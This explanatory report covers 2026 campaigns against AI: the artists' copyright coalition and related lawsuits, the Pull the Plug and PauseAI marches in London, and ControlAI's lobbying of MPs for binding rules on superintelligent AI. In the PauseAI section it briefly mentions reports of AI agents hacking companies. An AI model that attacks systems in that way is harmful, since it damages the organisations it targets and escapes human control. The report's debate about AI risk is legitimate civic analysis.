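PetaPixel's *Hollywood Stars and Visual Artists Kickstart Anti-AI Campaign* (2026) counted more than 700 signatories on the day of the launch, including Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett and Cyndi Lauper. By March, IPWatchdog's *A Response to Opposition of the 'Stealing Isn't Innovation' Campaign* (2026) counted more than 1,000 backers, including organisations. IBTimes UK reported around 800 signatories in June 2026, but that number was probably out of date. All these totals are much smaller than the 31,000 who had signed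 Newton-Rex's statement. The newer campaign had famous supporters and paid advertising.

### What the campaign says about slop

The signed statement does not mention slop, but the launch announcement mentions it three times in the version that a New York musicians' union reprinted in Allegro's *"Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign launches* (2026). The announcement first lists slop with misinformation and deepfakes as a result of unlicensed training. Later the coalition warns of a world with no human news, art or films, only "regurgitated slop".

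The third mention appears in an argument about the companies' own interests. The coalition argues that models need a steady supply of new human work, and that creators will produce less of it if they can't earn a living. Developers would then have to train on the output of other models, which could make new models worse, a problem researchers call model collapse.

Models do get worse in experiments where they are trained repeatedly on their own output. But models have continued to improve while AI content has spread across the web, so the argument is weak as a prediction about the near future. Licensing would not necessarily reduce slop either. A company that had paid every artist could still sell a generator to people who make slop videos, and might market it more aggressively to recover the cost.

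The coalition can therefore point to slop to explain why the public should care about a copyright dispute, though it would make the same demand even if every AI picture were excellent.

### What the courts have decided

US law allows some copying without permission under a doctrine called fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. A transformative use, meaning one that gives the material a new purpose, is more likely to qualify.

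AI companies say that training qualifies for an exception to copyright. Some of their defenders say that they shouldn't need one. An essay published by the Foundation for American Innovation (2025), a think tank, argues that copyright doesn't govern learning, whether by a brain or a machine. It proposes regulating what models produce, but not their training. An artist could then sue over a picture that copies theirs too closely, but not over the training. The problem with comparing the two kinds of learning is that a person can learn from a painting by looking at it, while a developer normally has to copy it first.

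In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on training AI with books. In one of the cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training was fair use but treated the company's library of pirated books separately. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). Campaigners can point to the size of the payment, but it settled claims about pirated copies, and the judge had already ruled that training was lawful.

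Meta won the other case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, on the evidence the plaintiffs had presented. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stressed that both decisions leave later cases to be decided on their own facts. The *Kadrey* judge, Vince Chhabria, suggested that other authors might win with the argument that a model could harm the market for human work by flooding it with competing material, even if none of that material copied a particular book. This is the closest the complaint about slop has come to a legal argument. However, Chhabria's reasoning concerns quantity and lost sales, so the quality of the competing books would not matter.

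The first appeal court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that closed in 2021, had built a search tool for lawyers. Its contractors wrote training questions using headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors at Thomson Reuters write for its Westlaw database. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeal court, held that copying 2,243 headnotes was not fair use.

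Ross argued that its customers never saw the headnotes, which it used only in training. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this argument failed because Ross used the headnotes for the same purpose as Westlaw, to help lawyers find relevant law, in a product it hoped would replace Westlaw. The court called the use "minimally transformative, at best" and noted that Ross could have written its questions from about ten million court opinions, which anyone may use, but chose the headnotes because they were easier.

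Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, welcomed the reasoning on behalf of the Copyright Alliance, a lobby group for copyright owners. But Ross's tool returned passages from existing court opinions and generated no text of its own. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. An illustrator could use the same reasoning to argue that an image generator serves the same purpose as an illustration and competes for the same commissions. A developer would answer that a general system has thousands of other uses.

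Licensing deals may influence how the courts rule. In a brief supporting the creators and publishers who are suing OpenAI in New York, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that a healthy market for training licences already exists, so a company that trains without a licence deprives owners of licensing income. By this reasoning, every deal that one AI company signs is evidence against another that refuses. The argument is partly circular, because owners lose licence fees only if the law entitles them to charge.

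The visual artists who sued in January 2023 still have no trial date, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). In September 2026 the judge postponed a hearing in the case to 29 September 2027, more than four and a half years after the artists filed their claim. The hearing will cover whether they can sue as a class and whether either side should win without a trial.

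Film studios have more money for such a fight. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that a judge has approved a procedure for Midjourney to copy all the images and videos used to train five generations of its models into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers. The evidence could show exactly what Midjourney took, though the studios will use it to protect their own films. Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that, as of 5 November 2026, US courts had not settled whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work.

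### Who would get the money

Some critics of the campaign doubt that licensing would help ordinary artists. In *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic*, Hogg and Garcia (2026) ask whether the alleged theft is collecting data from websites, training a model on it, or producing something too close to an original. Each would need a different remedy. Hogg works at the Foundation for American Innovation and Garcia at Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for an open internet.

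They expect a licensing rule to favour large media companies with big catalogues to license and large technology companies that can afford the fees. They also distrust the coalition's record industry members. In 2007 Universal Music had YouTube remove a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing because a Prince song was playing faintly in the background.

IPWatchdog's reply, written from the Copyright Alliance's side of the dispute, calls both organisations proxies for the AI industry but offers no evidence. Its better point is that independent artists have no bargaining power if companies don't need a licence. It adds that other industries already license independent work on a large scale, so AI companies could too.

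Both sides may be right. A legal right to refuse would be valuable to an illustrator who wants no part in AI, even if it never earned them anything. It looks less promising as a source of income. If a company divided $1.5 billion, the size of the Anthropic settlement, equally among a hundred million images, the owners would receive $15 per image. Someone with 200 pictures online would receive $3,000 once, which would not replace a career. A studio with millions of images would receive far more.

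### Congress and the UK government

The coalition launched its campaign partly to stop a change in the law. The notice that script.ie published warned that some members of Congress were considering proposals to exempt AI training from copyright. Such an exemption could allow future training on copyrighted work even if copyright holders won in court.

The campaign's supporters also want new laws. The NO FAKES Act would address the separate problem of deepfakes by giving people rights over digital copies of their voice and appearance. The TRAIN Act is closer to the campaign's demand because it would help copyright owners find out whether developers had used their work, and artists can't charge for a use they don't know about. Soon after the campaign's launch, McTier said in an interview for WWSG, a speakers' agency, that federal legislation was moving slowly but gaining support from both parties.

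The same notice presented the UK as a model, saying that more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, Damon Albarn and Annie Lennox, had helped defeat a similar exemption there. This claim was premature, because the government had still not responded to its consultation on AI and copyright, as the law firm Wiggin noted after the US launch. At a recent parliamentary hearing, ministers had heard a suggestion that the UK should follow Australia and rule out a broad exception for AI training. The musicians had made the plan politically difficult, but the delay did not give anyone a right to payment.

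### What professional artists report

The campaign speaks for people whose livelihoods are supposedly at risk. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 of them, including illustrators, graphic designers and tattoo artists, between October 2025 and January 2026. The researchers recruited 35 participants at a professional convention or through artists they trusted, and the other 343 online. The online participants had to show a portfolio or other evidence that they were professionals.

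Of the artists, 99% disliked generative AI, including 92% who disliked it strongly. About 85% never used it in their work, and most reported that it had harmed their careers.

| Reported effect of generative AI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Fewer opportunities to earn | 90% |
| Competition with generative AI | 80% |
| Worse prospects for career growth | 77% |
| Less secure jobs or less reliable clients | 75% |
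| Lower income | 54% |

The gap between the first and last rows suggests that many artists saw work disappearing before their own earnings fell, or found other work to make up for it. But these are the artists' own judgements, which the researchers did not check against earnings records.

The 99% figure describes the survey's participants and should not be read as an estimate for all artists. Jiang, who is also a professional illustrator, invited people from his own social networks, and the survey was openly about AI's effects on work, so it probably attracted people with strong objections. Most participants lived in North America or Europe. The survey is more useful for showing how artists' experiences differ.

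About a third of respondents said clients or employers encouraged them to use AI, a third said they were discouraged from using it, and a third reported neither. Freelancers more often had clients who rejected AI because of worries about copyright, quality or reputation. Employees of larger organisations were more likely to feel pressure to use it, and one recalled a boss saying that people who wanted a future at the company had to embrace AI. A few artists had gained from the backlash. One illustrator said the spread of AI pictures had brought in more customers who cared about handmade things.

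Only 43 of the respondents belonged to a union or similar body, although 137 worked in an industry that had them. The rest usually had to argue alone with a client or manager if they wanted to refuse AI.

### Refusing AI, and proving that you did

Taylor and colleagues interviewed 15 queer artists in the US for about an hour each. Most were amateurs, and only one earned a living mainly from art. Their work included fan fiction, crochet and video games. The researchers had invited both supporters and opponents of AI, but nine of the 15 disliked it, four were neutral and two liked it. A group this small can't show how common an opinion is, but the interviews record how artists explained their objections between March and May 2024, when the term "slop" was only beginning to reach the public.

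Consent was participants' central concern. They called the training "stealing", "theft" and "scummy". One compared it to tracing, which fan artists consider shameful unless someone has offered the drawing as a template. Another now showed their art only in person because they did not trust companies to respect an opt-out. One participant, however, feared that even a model trained with consent might produce pictures that demeaned people.

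They also complained about the output, often calling AI work "cheap" or saying that it lacked a soul. These complaints were frequently about labour too. One participant resented seeing AI illustrations where a publisher could have hired an illustrator, and another feared that managers would expect a week's work in two days.

Hostility to slop can create unpaid work for the artists it is meant to defend, because people now accuse even those who refuse AI of using it. Participants in the interviews looked for mistakes in hands to identify AI pictures, though one admitted that nobody can always tell. To guard against this, some fan artists had adopted a more distinctive style or recorded time-lapse videos of themselves drawing. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, one artist recorded the making of most pieces for the same reason.

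### Artists who use AI

Some artists in both studies did use AI, mostly for tasks they considered secondary. Survey respondents mentioned transcribing meetings and choosing marketing keywords, and a few used Photoshop's generative tools. A science-fiction writer whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed used AI to edit pitch letters but said she would never use it for her stories. Another participant saw nothing wrong with animators using it to make a job a bit easier.

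Others thought critics had chosen the wrong target. One interviewee wanted artists to spend less time debating whether anyone should use AI and more on workers' rights in creative industries. Another said artists would not fear replacement if they did not have to live off their art. On this view, the campaign's licensing scheme does not address the cause of that fear.

These arguments address the charge that AI art is worthless or that its users are cheats, but not the complaint about consent, since a careful artist with a good idea may still be using a model trained on other people's unlicensed pictures. Adobe has tried to address that complaint by training its Firefly generator largely on licensed and out-of-copyright images, but several artists in the survey distrusted Adobe too, and one had stopped using its software entirely for fear that Adobe would train AI on clients' work.

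A few of the interviewees missed the strange pictures that early generators made. One said those were more like art because viewers could see a machine struggling to understand things, while newer systems were intruding on what human artists do. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model may need far less training data to make surreal images than realistic ones. Developers of such a model could perhaps ask every artist for permission before training on their work.

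## Pull the Plug in the street and ControlAI in Parliament

The artists could organise through unions, record companies and professional bodies that already had members and money. The other two campaigns IBTimes UK named had to find their own supporters. Pull the Plug asks the public to march, while ControlAI asks politicians, one at a time, to sign a statement. PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, organised a march with Pull the Plug and shares ControlAI's fear that very powerful AI could wipe out humanity.

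### A film editor and a climate organiser

Pull the Plug began in the UK at the end of 2025. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, its founders were Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who had helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion. They wanted a popular movement whose main demand was that the government pay for citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out the assemblies' decisions.

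A citizens' assembly is a group of members of the public chosen by lot to roughly resemble the population. They hear evidence from experts, discuss it and make recommendations. Governments usually treat these as advice, but Pull the Plug wants them to be binding. Parliament would still have to pass any new law, so in practice ministers would need to promise in advance to propose whatever the assembly recommended.

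The demand for citizens' assemblies comes from climate activism. The third of Extinction Rebellion's three demands, "Decide Together", includes them. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer for the group pointed out how well Pull the Plug's aims fitted all three demands. Transformer noted that earlier movements on climate and economics had often called for assemblies but rarely made much progress.

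Few people showed enthusiasm for the idea online. Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* records a petition for almost exactly what Pull the Plug wants. It closed with 85 signatures in September 2025, a few months before the group started. Most petitions fail because nobody publicises them, so this doesn't prove that people disliked the idea, but the founders can hardly have taken it from widespread anger online.

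In an early version of its homepage, from February 2026, Pull the Plug conceded that AI was helpful for spell checks and DIY tips. It complained that employers were replacing workers with AI, and that a quarter of British teenagers used chatbots for mental health support. It also objected to the government, army, police and courts using AI, which it said discriminates against women and minorities and might one day "go rogue".

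The word "slop" did not appear. In the closest passage, Pull the Plug complained that AI produces videos, images and text "for next to no money" by copying people who had neither agreed nor been paid, which is also the artists' objection to training. The group did not complain that the videos were bad or that people could not keep them out of their feeds.

Pull the Plug also rejects the "anti-AI" label that journalists usually give it. In *About Us*, the group describes itself as a non-violent grassroots movement that is not against technology but objects to a few American companies making decisions for everyone else. The same page lists five team members by first name, with roles in content, campaigning, fundraising, technology and media. The group is funded by memberships, foundations and individual gifts, but it names no foundation and gives no amounts.

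### From OpenAI's office to a church hall

Pull the Plug held its first large event, the March Against the Machines, on Saturday 28 February 2026. Its sign-up form, *March Against The Machines*, addressed young people, workers, parents, campaigners and anyone else who thought something was wrong. It promised free food and hot drinks, and said people would be able to tell their children about the country's first AI march.

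Its main partner was PauseAI UK. The independent news site Real Media reported that other groups brought their own causes. Mad Youth Organise wants a tax on big technology companies to pay for mental health programmes, and Black Sox seeks equity for Africa and the Global South. Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies, ran the discussion at the end.

The marchers gathered outside OpenAI's London office on Pentonville Road, then walked to the offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and finally Google, all near King's Cross station. On the way, they briefly stopped traffic on a main road. At each office a host warmed up the crowd and introduced speakers. The day ended at a church in Bloomsbury.

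The speeches covered a range of subjects. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, attacked corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Tom Stoneham, a philosopher at the University of York, said that developers of 140 planned data centres had asked for 50 gigawatts of electricity, while the country's demand had peaked at 45 on the coldest day that February. Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, warned about autonomous weapons and argued that countries could cooperate on AI as they had on nuclear arms. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, had worked in the AI industry for twelve years before quitting.

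Marchers' concerns were just as varied. Many mentioned data centres and water. One of three picture-book authors and illustrators had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". Several people told Transformer that most uses of AI, such as making memes, were frivolous and not worth the downsides. A musician proposed a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses. Extinction Rebellion's volunteer talked to a lawyer who happened to see the march. The lawyer used AI every day to draft documents, thought it sometimes wrote better than he did, and worried about his job.

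In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), a marcher described hearing people chant "Stop the slop! Stop the slop!" The marcher did not join in because they were not worried about slop. They liked "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!" and hated a chant that told "techbros" to get back in the basement. Slop was probably a minor theme, since Transformer, Real Media and the Extinction Rebellion volunteer all described the march at some length without mentioning it.

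### How many people marched

Estimates of the crowd ranged from a hundred to "thousands". The Spectator columnist Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, counted 100 activists at the opening rally. PauseAI (2026) reported more than 300 in its press release.

| Who counted | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Evans | 100 | The rally before the march |
| Real Media | "Around a couple of hundred" | People who went to the company offices |
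| *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* | About 300, probably between 200 and 500 | The march |
| Transformer | 300 | The march at its peak |
| PauseAI | More than 300 | The march |
| Pull the Plug, as told to Transformer | 500 | The whole day, including the assembly |
| Extinction Rebellion UK | "Thousands" | The march |

The best estimate of the march's size is about 300 people. Evans's lower figure is for the start of the march, and people often join late. "Thousands" can't be right, because PauseAI had an incentive to report a large crowd and claimed only a few more than 300.

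Pull the Plug's figure of 500 is possible but looks high. Nearly everyone at the assembly had presumably marched, so it would add few people to the total. The marcher who wrote about the day sat at a table of six and saw about a dozen tables, which suggests around 70 people were at the assembly. For the total to reach 500, about 200 people must have joined the march at some point but missed its peak.

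Even 300 people was a record for a British protest about AI. PauseAI's protest the previous summer had attracted a few dozen. Transformer pointed out that the march was still tiny compared with London's large demonstrations on other subjects. It was also much smaller than the online audience for complaints about AI. One of the viral videos that IBTimes UK linked to Pull the Plug had a thousand times as many views as the march had participants.

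### Two camps and two demands

Campaigners on AI often belong to one of two camps. AI safety campaigners worry mainly that people will lose control of very capable systems, with possibly fatal results. Present-harms campaigners worry about what AI already does to jobs, art, privacy and the environment. People in each camp sometimes think the other distracts from the real problem. Both camps took part in the London march, but it did not settle their disagreement.

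It helped that the groups did not have to agree on a single demand. On its page for the event, PauseAI asked the heads of AI companies to support a "pause in principle", a promise to stop developing more powerful systems if every competitor stopped at the same time and independent auditors checked that they had. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would support such a pause, so PauseAI aimed mainly at the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Pull the Plug asked the government for assemblies. The coalition's joint statement, summarised in MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), included both requests.

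The two demands are compatible, but meeting one would not necessarily lead to the other. Members of an assembly might hear the evidence and decide against a pause, or care more about facial recognition. PauseAI's supporters would then have helped create a binding process that rejected their main demand. A pause would also leave today's chatbots and image generators running, so it would do little for an illustrator who had lost work to them.

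The groups shared a wish to slow AI down and a distrust of the companies. Fournes told the crowd that people with different concerns had all reached the same conclusion. Outside Meta, the host asked protesters whether they trusted the technology giants to protect their jobs, data and children, and they shouted "no" each time. Lurken told Transformer that both sides had good points and did not have to compete.

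Some marchers were less happy. The one who disliked the slop chant believed that AI companies were close to building something that would kill everyone, but otherwise expected AI to be good for people. This marcher found most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and thought general hostility to big technology companies had drowned out the warnings about extinction. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, the blogger sayyesdono complained instead of too much "doomer" rhetoric, and thought the speakers were spreading the industry's hype by describing AI as hugely powerful.

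Each critic thought the other camp had dominated, which is roughly what one would expect if the crowd was mixed. It isn't clear which group brought more people. The marcher estimated that half the placards were PauseAI's and a third were Pull the Plug's, but a commenter who had looked at online sign-ups guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one. Organisers had handed out placards at the start, so the placard count may reflect who printed them more than who brought the most people.

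At the assembly in the church, people discussed in small groups what worried them about AI and what to do about it, and each table then reported to the room. At the marcher's table, three people worried mostly about extinction and three about other things. The summary of the whole discussion put extinction first in a long list. Everyone at another table agreed that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp, which is close to the "Microslop" complaint about AI features nobody asked for.

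This was not the kind of citizens' assembly that Pull the Plug demands, because its members had chosen to go on a protest march. One commenter on the marcher's account called an assembly of protesters "pretty silly" for that reason. Another answered that it could still be useful, since people who talk after a march may remember more, make friends and come back. The meeting may have helped the movement, but it couldn't show what the public wants.

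The alliance also weakened PauseAI's focus. The marcher still felt positive about the group, but would probably avoid another protest organised with people whose politics were so different. A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied that the march had been bigger and the message had lost little. The volunteer also argued that people who worry about losing power over their lives may come to worry about extinction.

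### What the groups did next

In the weeks after the march, Pull the Plug put up posters at OpenAI's London office to protest against the company's role in warfare. *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), a log of disputes over AI kept by academics in the Contentious Politics of AI Network, recorded the action. Pull the Plug later started a campaign in universities and held local meetings in London.

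PauseAI grew quickly in September, for reasons unrelated to slop. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit and warned that AI could soon wipe out humanity. There were also reports of AI agents hacking companies. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher had put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. According to Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026), tens of thousands of people then signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. Its supporters protested outside Downing Street on 15 September.

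Joseph Miller, the group's UK director, told Foot that only he and one other person took part in the first PauseAI protest in the country, in 2023. He said the group had grown steadily since then, and that "suddenly the message clicks". Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* interviewed Laiba Rehman, a volunteer who had put her astrophysics studies on hold because she thought AI might cause human extinction within two years. She helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon's warning.

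This is some of the clearest evidence about what recruits people to a campaign on AI. By September, complaints about slop had been widespread for more than a year, and PauseAI had been growing gradually. Slop may still recruit some people, but it didn't cause PauseAI's largest known jump in support, which came right after a warning from inside an AI company.

On 21 November PauseAI held what it called its largest rally yet, with around 1,000 people. On 5 December Pull the Plug held its second March Against the Machines. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that hundreds of people walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon. *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం* (Kumar, 2026), a report for a Telugu-language news site, describes the same route and stresses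 the protesters' fears about jobs and inequality.

Pull the Plug partnered this time with Extinction Rebellion, Lurken's old group. Pull the Plug and PauseAI held their big autumn events separately, though PauseAI's supporters may have gone to both, since Pull the Plug had invited any organisation with concerns about AI. If both crowd figures are right, PauseAI's rally was more than three times the size of the February march. The figure for Pull the Plug's own march, "hundreds", is too vague to show whether it had grown.

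Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* shows which networks the group depends on. The form for the December march let people join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. It had no bloc for artists or people tired of their feeds, though anyone could choose "other". The group also arranged pay-what-you-can buses and an evening of placard-making with food.

After the December march, Pull the Plug planned a public meeting about the results of a citizens' assembly on AI, which the group's *Let People Control AI* called the UK's first major one. Since February, the group had threatened to set up an assembly itself if the government preferred to listen to lobbyists. Its homepage still asked the government to fund binding assemblies, so whoever organised this one, the campaign had not yet won its main demand.

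### Did slop start Pull the Plug?

The slop backlash could have had some influence on Pull the Plug. The group began just as dictionaries were choosing "slop" as their word of the year, so its founders must have known about the backlash. Some marchers chanted about slop, and others complained about memes. The group may well have gained a few supporters who were sick of AI videos.

Pull the Plug drew its message from outside the slop backlash. Its February homepage, both sign-up forms and its December homepage complain about jobs, surveillance, copyright, data centres, misinformation and discrimination, but never use the word "slop". Misinformation overlaps with what some Reddit users called slop, but it is a much older worry about the internet. The demand for assemblies and one of the two founders came from the climate movement, which had experience of organising street protests.

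IBTimes UK described Pull the Plug mainly as something people share online. Videos may have helped people hear of it, but organising a march also required a church hall, stewards, partner groups, police liaison and a date. The academics' log reflects this division. It records Pull the Plug's launch among campaign news and doesn't connect it to a separate entry on AI slop, which covers Reddit users' complaints about Pinterest and the library service Hoopla's agreement to remove AI-generated books.

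### Briefing politicians one at a time

In autumn 2023, before most people had heard of AI slop, ControlAI was campaigning in London ahead of the government's international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), a group with a similar aim, reported that in a poll by ControlAI and the polling company YouGov, 60% of people in the UK supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, has often spoken for it in public.

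ControlAI started approaching British politicians in December 2024, when it had no contacts among them. The fullest account of this work is an assessment that lgonza (2026) and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about doing good efficiently. ControlAI's staff write to members of parliament without an introduction and ask for a meeting. There they explain the risk of extinction from AI and ask the politician to sign a statement. They then encourage supportive politicians to speak publicly, and finally to act in Parliament by calling debates or proposing laws. About three of the group's 9 to 15 employees did this work in the UK.

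The statement notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It says that specialised AI benefits science, medicine and growth, but warns that superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people, would endanger national and global security. It urges the UK to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

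Politicians can sign the statement without supporting a pause or a ban. Its only request is that the government keep a promise it had already made, which makes it easier for members of the governing party to sign. The statement does not cover slop, copyright or anything else in people's feeds. Its praise for specialised AI would also suit politicians enthusiastic about the technology.

By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The following month, IBTimes UK reported more than 100, which was correct but a little low.

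| Part of the campaign | Result by 5 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meetings | More than 160 |
| Politicians who signed after a meeting, if they were not already supporters | 48.5% |
| Signatures | 125 |
| Email subscribers in the UK | About 50,000 |
| Emails that UK subscribers sent to politicians | More than 10,000 |
| Signatures that came from those emails | 5 to 10 |

Even if all 160 meetings were with different politicians who were not yet supporters, a success rate of 48.5% would produce about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so must mostly have come from people who signed by email or before the meeting began. That is still an achievement, but a large minority needed little persuasion in person. Emails from the public brought in about one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 sent.

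ControlAI has also used news about present harms to get attention. Miotti appeared on Sky News to discuss the risks of AI during the scandal over Grok's sexual images, according to The Contentious Politics of AI Network. That scandal was about deepfakes, not slop, and it came more than a year after the briefings started.

### Is 125 signatures a lot?

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it had been among the fastest and most efficient. They declared a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff founded. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The authors also recommend giving it more money, so their conclusions need checking against their own figures.

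Two of the eight are hard to compare because they did not recruit members of parliament. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months. The last two columns of the table show the assessment's totals divided by its figures for time and parliamentary staff.

| Campaign | Cause | Supporters | Time | Per year | Per year for each parliamentary worker |
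|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Rules for powerful AI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | 31 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask | A climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 6–12 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 22–45 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Opposition to net zero policies | About 50 | 3 years | 17 | 8–33 |
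| Conservative Environment Network | Conservative support for environmental principles | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 2–3 |
| Results UK | International development | 375 | 40 years | 9 | 1–2 |

ControlAI gained supporters faster than any campaign except The Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth launched in 2005 with a coalition of more than 100 organisations and about 200,000 letter-writers. Supporters of The Big Ask only had to add their names to a parliamentary motion, which is easier than endorsing a disputed claim about extinction, as ControlAI's supporters did.

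The assessment's claim that ControlAI gained more supporters per parliamentary worker than Zero Hour did is weaker. It estimates that Zero Hour had one or two such workers, which gives between 22 and 45 supporters a year for each, and ControlAI's 31 is in the middle of that range. ControlAI's total staff of 9 to 15 employees also wasn't much smaller than Zero Hour's team of about 15 people, who were mostly volunteers.

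The averages over long periods also put older campaigns at a disadvantage, because a group usually signs up the most sympathetic politicians first and then slows down. Results UK has been campaigning for 40 years and ControlAI for 16 months. A fairer test would compare every campaign's first 16 months.

lgonza and the co-author argue that ControlAI had no head start, because it had no founders in Parliament, no celebrity supporters, no established organisation behind it and no existing public sentiment on the issue. ControlAI's own poll from 2023 casts doubt on the last of these. If 60% of people already supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans, a politician had little to fear from signing a milder statement. On the other hand, agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, and few of those people had probably ever raised the matter with their MP.

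The paper acknowledges the biggest gap in the evidence, which is that nobody knows how many of the 125 would have reached similar views anyway, since the news has been full of warnings about AI. It treats ControlAI as the main cause because politicians in other countries had not spoken out in the same way. That is plausible, though the UK also hosted the first AI safety summit and is home to Google DeepMind, so its politicians had other reasons to take an interest.

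### From signatures to law

By May 2026 ControlAI's supporters had obtained two debates in the House of Lords, and MPs had approved time for a third, outside the main Commons chamber. The most concrete result was an amendment to a government cyber security bill. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and Alex Sobel, an MP who supports the group, proposed it on 18 March.

The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such an emergency, including the development of superintelligent AI. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru backed it, among them the left-wing Labour MP John McDonnell and the right-wing Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne. The Commons had not considered it when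 lgonza's assessment came out.

Any MP can propose an amendment, but passing one against the government's wishes takes a majority. ControlAI had the support of about 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7%. The Big Ask had the support of 64%, and the government announced a climate bill 18 months after that campaign began. The People's Pledge had only 87 MPs, but many Conservatives already wanted a referendum and were willing to defy their leaders to get one. ControlAI has far less support than The Big Ask had and, so far, no similar group of MPs willing to rebel.

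Ministers decide which bills the government introduces, and the AI industry has far better access to them than ControlAI does. Between late 2024 and late 2025, according to the assessment, industry and its allies had at least 530 meetings with ministers about AI, while ControlAI had about one. At the department responsible for technology, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind alone had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry. Meetings don't prove influence. But ControlAI deliberately concentrates on ordinary MPs and peers, so its support is strongest among people who have less control over new laws than ministers do.

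IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that, after the September warnings, more than 70 MPs and peers urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support restrictions on superintelligent AI. They can't simply be added to the 125, since many politicians may have backed both appeals. A few days later Burnham's deputy, Louise Haigh, told a trade union conference that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of AI and was ready to work with other countries, but she did not announce a bill.

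Artists had more success with the same government that year. The Contentious Politics of AI Network reported in its February and March update that ministers had backed away from their plan to make it easier to train AI on copyrighted work, and credited the artists' campaign. The artists needed ministers to drop a proposal, whereas ControlAI needs them to write and pass a new law that a powerful industry may resist. Mills reported that in December officials were still debating where to set the threshold for mandatory oversight.

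## Who was coordinating: campaigners, slop pages and foreign accounts

Pull the Plug, PauseAI and ControlAI coordinate their supporters openly, publishing their dates, demands and partners. In the US, data centre investors have accused their opponents of hidden coordination, saying that foreign accounts, mostly Chinese, are stirring up much of the anger online. Some such accounts exist. Hundreds of Facebook pages also post AI-generated pictures attacking data centres, so some of the opposition to AI now reaches people as AI slop.

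### What "coordinated" can mean

People use the word for at least five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who runs it | What they want | What they hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open campaign | A named group and its members | A change in law or policy | Usually little, though some don't name their donors |
| Slop pages | Page owners, usually anonymous | Income from adverts and links | Who and where they are |
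| State media | A government | To promote its view of events | Often nothing |
| Influence operation | A state, or a contractor working for one | To sway opinion | Who controls the accounts |
| Astroturfing | A company or lobby group | Public support, or the look of it | That the support is paid for or centrally run |

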